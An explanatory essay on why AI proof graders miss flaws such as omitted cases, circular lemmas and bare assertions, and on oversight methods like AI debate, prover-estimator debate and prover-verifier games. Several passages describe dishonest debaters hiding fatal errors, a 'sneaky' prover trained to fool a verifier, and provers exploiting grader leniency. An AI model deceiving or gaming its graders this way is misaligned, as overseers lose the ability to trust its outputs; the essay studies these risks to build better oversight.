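Here is a short proof that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3:

1. If $n = 3k$, then $n^2 = 3 \cdot 3k^2$, which leaves remainder 0.
2. If $n = 3k+1$, then $n^2 = 3(3k^2+2k)+1$, which leaves remainder 1.
3. So every square leaves remainder 0 or 1.

All three statements are true, and so is the theorem. But the proof omits numbers of the form $3k+2$, such as 2, 5 and 8, so it doesn't establish the theorem. The missing case takes one line, since $(3k+2)^2 = 3(3k^2+4k+1)+1$.

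A grader that has to name the first wrong step could give several answers, depending on what counts as wrong:

| Convention | Answer |
|---|---|
| A step is wrong only if it says something false | No error |
| A step is wrong if it doesn't follow from what came before | Step 3 |
| An omission belongs where the missing text should have been | Between steps 2 and 3, which has no index |
| An expert may leave out routine work | No error |

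For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues chose step 3, since they place a case missing from the whole proof at its conclusion. If the omission is in the derivation of an intermediate result, their annotators mark the step that states the result and everything that depends on it. The instructions illustrate this with a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only the integers among the positive ones. The conclusion of the positive case is then wrong. (The division into positive and negative numbers also leaves out zero, which the instructions don't mention.)

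The graders in the tests didn't receive this rule. Their prompt defines a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with the earlier steps and the problem. Step 3 is consistent with steps 1 and 2, although it doesn't follow from them, so a grader that took the prompt literally would pass it and lose marks. Strong models probably apply the usual standard for proofs anyway, but this difference in wording may explain why weaker models missed some of the errors.

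The flaw would be much easier to report if the proof began with "Every integer has the form $3k$ or $3k+1$", because that sentence is false and $n = 2$ refutes it. The prover never states the division into cases, so the proof contains no sentence that a counterexample could refute.

### How flaws spread over several steps

Graders also overlook missing cases in real solutions. One Hard2Verify problem asks for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that $\lfloor\alpha\rfloor + \lfloor2\alpha\rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$ is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. To rule out all other numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote $\alpha$ as an integer $m$ plus a fraction $\beta$, but considered only odd $m$ with $\beta$ of at least 2/3. The annotators objected that this leaves out even $m$ with $\beta$ below 1/3, which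 includes $\alpha = 2.2$, and that the solution applied a theorem without giving the estimate the theorem needs or saying how to choose $n$. Seed-OSS-36B, the open grader whose mistakes Pandit and colleagues examined, accepted the step.

Sometimes the flaw is in how two passages fit together. The Gemini 2.5 Pro solution that proved an equality at a single point went on to compare coefficients, but the annotators noted that the equality was "not a polynomial identity, so coefficients need not match". For example, $x^2$ and $x$ are equal at $x = 1$, but matching their coefficients would give $1 = 0$. Comparing coefficients is a standard step, so it looks fine to a reader who remembers the earlier equation but forgets that it was proved for only one value.

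The same thing happens when a proof uses an earlier result as if it were stronger than it is. In an International Mathematical Olympiad solution from Barkallah and colleagues, a lemma misuses a correct proposition about $d$ and $-d$. The lemma's argument would work if the proposition were strong enough. By the usual convention the error is in the lemma, although neither passage looks wrong on its own.

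In a circular proof, every inference can be valid. Suppose Lemma 1 says that if $a^2$ is even, then $a$ is even, and its proof cites Lemma 2. Lemma 2 says that if $a$ is odd, then $a^2$ is odd, and its proof cites Lemma 1. Each lemma follows from the other, and both are true, but the proof establishes neither. Citing a later lemma is normal, so a grader has no obvious reason to object to either citation on its own.

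A proof can also assert its main point without arguing for it, as in one submission whose referee reports appear in FirstProofGradingBench. The problem was to determine whether a certain order-reversing map exists on a family of geometric objects called tropical linear spaces. The submission defines a map and then states that this map turns one relation into another, "which is precisely the asserted reversal of containment". The referees objected that the submission gives no calculation or argument for this. A grader can quote the statement but may not be able to refute it, because it could be true.

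Another submission vaguely defines a "boundary piece" $X$ as a kind of algebra "whose elements are treated as $X$-compact operators", so the definition of $X$ already uses $X$. The referees called the definition incorrect and imprecise. Such a definition can affect every later step that uses the term, because whether a step holds may depend on how the term is read.

Finally, a step can contain so many inferences that flagging it does little to locate an error. Sun's grader processed such a step in a valid proof about the topology of manifolds. The step combined two claims, one linking an invariant called the signature to a standard map in the field, the other linking it to a characteristic class. The grader split the step into three, one for each claim and one for combining them. If it had rejected the step without splitting it, a reader wouldn't have known which claim was in doubt.

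Benchmarks provide little evidence of how often graders miss such flaws. Hard2Verify assigns each omission to a step, and Pandit and colleagues don't report separate scores for omissions and false statements. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to attach every referee objection to an exact passage of the submission. This makes the objections easier to compare with a grader's, but it also gives every error in the benchmark a location, even when the referees objected to something missing.

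### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the error

Sometimes a reader knows that an argument must be wrong but can't find the error. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in work on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI debaters defend different answers and break their claims into smaller ones, until a person can judge a single small claim. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the judge sees only one path through the argument because a version that a person could follow in full may be far too long for the AI to write out.

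In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of this method with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

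Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a primality test, which doesn't reveal the factors. In a slightly tightened version of the example, a dishonest debater claims that the number $N$ is prime and picks some number $X$ below $\sqrt{N}$. The argument has two parts:

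1. $N$ has no prime factor up to $X$.
2. $N$ has no prime factor between $X$ and $\sqrt{N}$.

Together these would imply that $N$ is prime, so one of them must be false. But if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could also find the factor by repeatedly choosing the half that contains it and dividing that half again. About 1,000 choices would be enough. No known method finds the factor efficiently on an ordinary computer, so the debater can't point to the error.

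The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument and say that the proof of the primality test must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work here, because a judge could see that the test is much easier to verify than the absence of factors. But they built less recognizable versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

In their method, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from this claim to the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer relies on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

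Checking a sample of steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 100 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random finds the flaw only 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in a sound argument.

A proof grader has an advantage over such a judge because it can read the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computation to check every step, the debaters can write out their arguments in full and have a model check them. The problem returns if some steps are too hard for the grader. Suppose a long proof claims that every continuous function has a derivative at some point. A grader that knows Weierstrass's example, a continuous function with no derivative anywhere, can be sure the proof is wrong but may still find every step plausible. Besides giving a step number or answering "no error", a first-error grader would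 need the option to report that a proof is flawed at an unknown location.

### Making the prover locate the disagreement

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the error. In earlier versions of debate, the opponent had to choose which part of the argument to attack. In theirs, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob take these steps:

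1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until a person can judge the result.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob doesn't have to know which of the two claims is false. He can call each 50% likely, and Alice then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't do this reliably. If neither player can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

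Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using only about as much computation as she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect whether the main claim is true.

Without this condition, a dishonest Bob could defeat a valid argument by rating every claim slightly too low. Suppose a theorem depends on 20 true lemmas and Bob rates each at 95%. Each estimate is only slightly off, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. But together the estimates are consistent with a zero probability that all 20 lemmas are true, because the 5% chances of failure could fall in 20 non-overlapping scenarios.

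The protocol then rejects her argument although it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. Stability affects only how many correct arguments the protocol accepts, and an honest Bob can defeat wrong arguments even without stability.

They consider stability a natural requirement where human judgments are imprecise. In software, for example, a programmer can use many tests to support the claim that some code works, so doubt about any one test matters little. Mathematical proofs are usually less stable, since a single false lemma can destroy the whole argument. A proof is more stable if it reaches the theorem by several independent routes, but mathematicians rarely write proofs that way. The method therefore suits proofs best when the grader can be nearly certain about each small claim, which is also when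 obfuscation is already less of a problem.

The theorem itself once had a flaw that came from a definition. An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error, replaced the definition with one that uses the probability of each claim by itself, and became authors of the corrected paper.

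### Labels for missing arguments

A simpler remedy is to let proof graders object that a step is unjustified without showing that it is false. In the remainder proof, a grader could then reject step 3 because it doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. The difficulty is deciding how much a proof may leave out.

In their competition experiments, Barkallah and colleagues had the block checker put each objection into one of three classes:

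| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Genuine gap | Closing the gap would take a substantial new argument |
| Acceptable elision | The step is correct, and an expert would find it obvious or not need the justification |
| Local repair | The justification is wrong, but a small change fixes it |

A grader could accept the missing case in the remainder proof as an elision, since the conclusion is true and an expert can fill in the case at once. Under the Hard2Verify rule, the same omission makes the proof incorrect. A student who forgot the case and an expert who thought it too easy to mention would write the same text, so no grader can tell from the proof alone which of them wrote it.

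For the First Proof submissions, Barkallah and colleagues used a format that makes missing arguments easier to see. If the original asserts a claim without proving it, the rewriter has to write "None" as the proof of that module. The block checker then tries to fill the gap from the context and standard knowledge, and rejects the module if this would take a substantial new idea. For the submission on tropical linear spaces, the checker would get the claim about reversed containment with no proof under it, whereas in the original the claim comes at the end of a technical passage and reads like a conclusion.

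The checker's instructions also say that several fillable gaps "do not compound into one". A proof with 20 routine omissions is indeed valid if all 20 are true and easy to prove. But if the checker's judgment that a gap is fillable is right only 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 36%. A prover could exploit this by spreading a hard argument over many small omissions.

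Sun's rule that the grader must verify every step handles bare assertions even when the grader can't refute them. It might also turn an omission into a false statement. To derive step 3 of the remainder proof from steps 1 and 2, the grader would have to write that every integer has the form $3k$ or $3k+1$, and could then see that 2 has neither form. But the grader risks supplying the missing case itself and accepting the proof, since one extra line of algebra may not look like a different argument.

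### Checking how the parts fit together

A dependency graph records which results each part of a proof uses. Barkallah and colleagues require this graph to have no cycles because their block checker takes cited results as true. Given the circular pair of lemmas, the checker would pass Lemma 1 because Lemma 2 implies it, and Lemma 2 because Lemma 1 implies it. The cycle is visible only in the graph, where a simple program can find it once the citations are explicit.

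They don't report an example of a circular proof, so it is unclear how well this works in practice. The rewriter has instructions to order the modules so that each uses only earlier ones. A circular proof has no such order, so the rewriter might repair the argument or drop a citation to produce one. The cycle would also be absent from the graph if a lemma restated the theorem in different words and the rewriter didn't notice.

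The graph doesn't show that a case is missing. In the remainder proof, the theorem depends on two correct results, and there is no cycle. The modular format still helps, because the grader judges the last inference in a separate call. There it sees the two cases and the conclusion without the algebra, which makes the gap easier to notice.

A grader can also ask one question about the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano added such a question to the rules of debate because dishonest debaters could combine correct claims into a misleading argument, which left the honest debater no false claim to attack. The new rules let debaters argue about which answer the claims supported overall.

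For First Proof, Barkallah and colleagues put a similar check before the main grading. A model compares the original problem with what the submission proves and must reject any submission that adds an assumption, proves a weaker conclusion, covers only some of the cases or answers a different question. This check could catch the incomplete proof that Huang and Yang's grader accepted in the experiment by Dang and colleagues.

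In the modular pipeline, however, the model is given only the theorem, its proof and the statements of the supporting results, and it must assume those results are true. If a lemma claims something for all positive numbers but its proof covers only the integers, this check will miss the mistake, and the block checker has to find it when reading the lemma's proof. Both the pipeline and the direct reader used the whole-proof check, so the experiment doesn't show how much the check contributed.

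Shifting definitions need a different kind of check. Barnes and Christiano noticed that debaters would make ambiguous statements and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Their solution was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A developer could do the same with a prover by asking separate copies what a term means at two places in the proof. If the answers differ, the grader has specific evidence of a flaw. This would work only if the developer still has access to the prover, which rules out proofs from unknown sources.

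### Requiring a structure from the prover

Many of these checks would be easier if the prover wrote the proof in a suitable form from the start. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed one such form for human authors, the structured proof, in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). A structured proof is a hierarchy of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, which can consist of further numbered steps, and readers can go as deep as they need. Each level ends with a step called "Q.E.D.", where the author explains why the steps above it prove the goal.

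In this format the remainder proof would look something like this:

1. Case $n = 3k$. The remainder is 0, since $n^2 = 3 \cdot 3k^2$.
2. Case $n = 3k+1$. The remainder is 1, since $n^2 = 3(3k^2+2k)+1$.
3. Q.E.D. By steps 1 and 2, because every integer has one of these forms.

The omission is now a false statement in step 3. If the author had written only "by steps 1 and 2", a grader could still object to step 3, because its only purpose is to show that the earlier steps are enough. The format also requires the author to state what each step depends on, which exposes circular arguments. It can't stop an author from writing a vague step or giving a false reason, and structured proofs are longer than ordinary ones.

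Instead of prescribing a format, developers can train a prover to write in whatever way is easiest to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with grade-school problems that have known answers. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. Their method repeats three kinds of training:

- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
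- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier difficult examples. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Although training used only a small model as the verifier, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

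This last result matters for proof training because a prover rewarded only for the grader's approval has the same incentive as the sneaky prover when it can't find a valid proof. Kirchner and colleagues could reward the helpful prover only for correct solutions because they knew the answers. With proofs, the developer would need experts or a better grader to determine which are correct. Training can make wrong solutions more convincing too, so an unusually clear style isn't by itself evidence that a proof is valid.

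Developers may be able to get more legible proofs without this kind of training. Barkallah and colleagues cite a study in which models became better at picking out correct solutions as the number of candidates grew, partly because larger pools tended to contain solutions that were easier to check. A developer who already generates many proofs could therefore choose the more legible ones. As with training, this would help only if the grader doesn't mistake a clear style for a valid argument.

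### Valid proofs that leave things out

Any rule against missing arguments can also reject a good proof for being short. Hard2Verify's annotators are more lenient and accept a case that the author only calls similar to an earlier one, provided that it is. By that standard, adding "the case $3k+2$ is similar" would make the remainder proof valid. The addition contains no calculation, but it shows that the author knows about the case and gives the grader a definite claim to check.

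Unstated conventions are harder to handle because the author may not realize that anything is missing. One of the rejected valid proofs relied on an unstated assumption that a certain group is linear. The grader accepted the proof after Sun stated this assumption and added a sketch of the reference solution. The sketch may also have helped, so the result doesn't show that stating the assumption would have been enough.

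Sun presents the original rejection as a sign of care, and writes in the introduction that the standard whole-proof grader "simply ignored this subtle leap". But the results section lists the same proof among the valid ones that the simpler graders kept rejecting, so the case is weak evidence that only a strict step-level grader has trouble with unstated conventions.

Barkallah and colleagues gave their block checkers different instructions for competition solutions and research proofs. In the competition experiments, the checker had to treat a proof as incorrect if it used a term with different meanings in different places, and could not resolve the ambiguity itself. For First Proof, the checker had to look for a coherent reading that made every use of the term correct, and adopt it if one existed. It could object to an ambiguous term only if some important step failed under every reasonable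 reading.

The more generous rule should reduce false rejections in research mathematics, where notation varies and authors write for specialists. But it conflicts with the same prompt's instruction that a repair may not add an assumption to the result. Both instructions could apply to the valid proofs that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The checker should accept the division if specialists reading the problem would take these entries to be positive, and reject it if that is an extra assumption, but the prompt doesn't make clear which case applies.

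A developer could avoid some of these disputes by having the prover list the conventions it relies on before the proof begins. The grader could then check once whether the problem allows each one, instead of finding a missing condition in the middle of a calculation. The list would also make it harder for a prover to introduce a convenient assumption and later call it standard.
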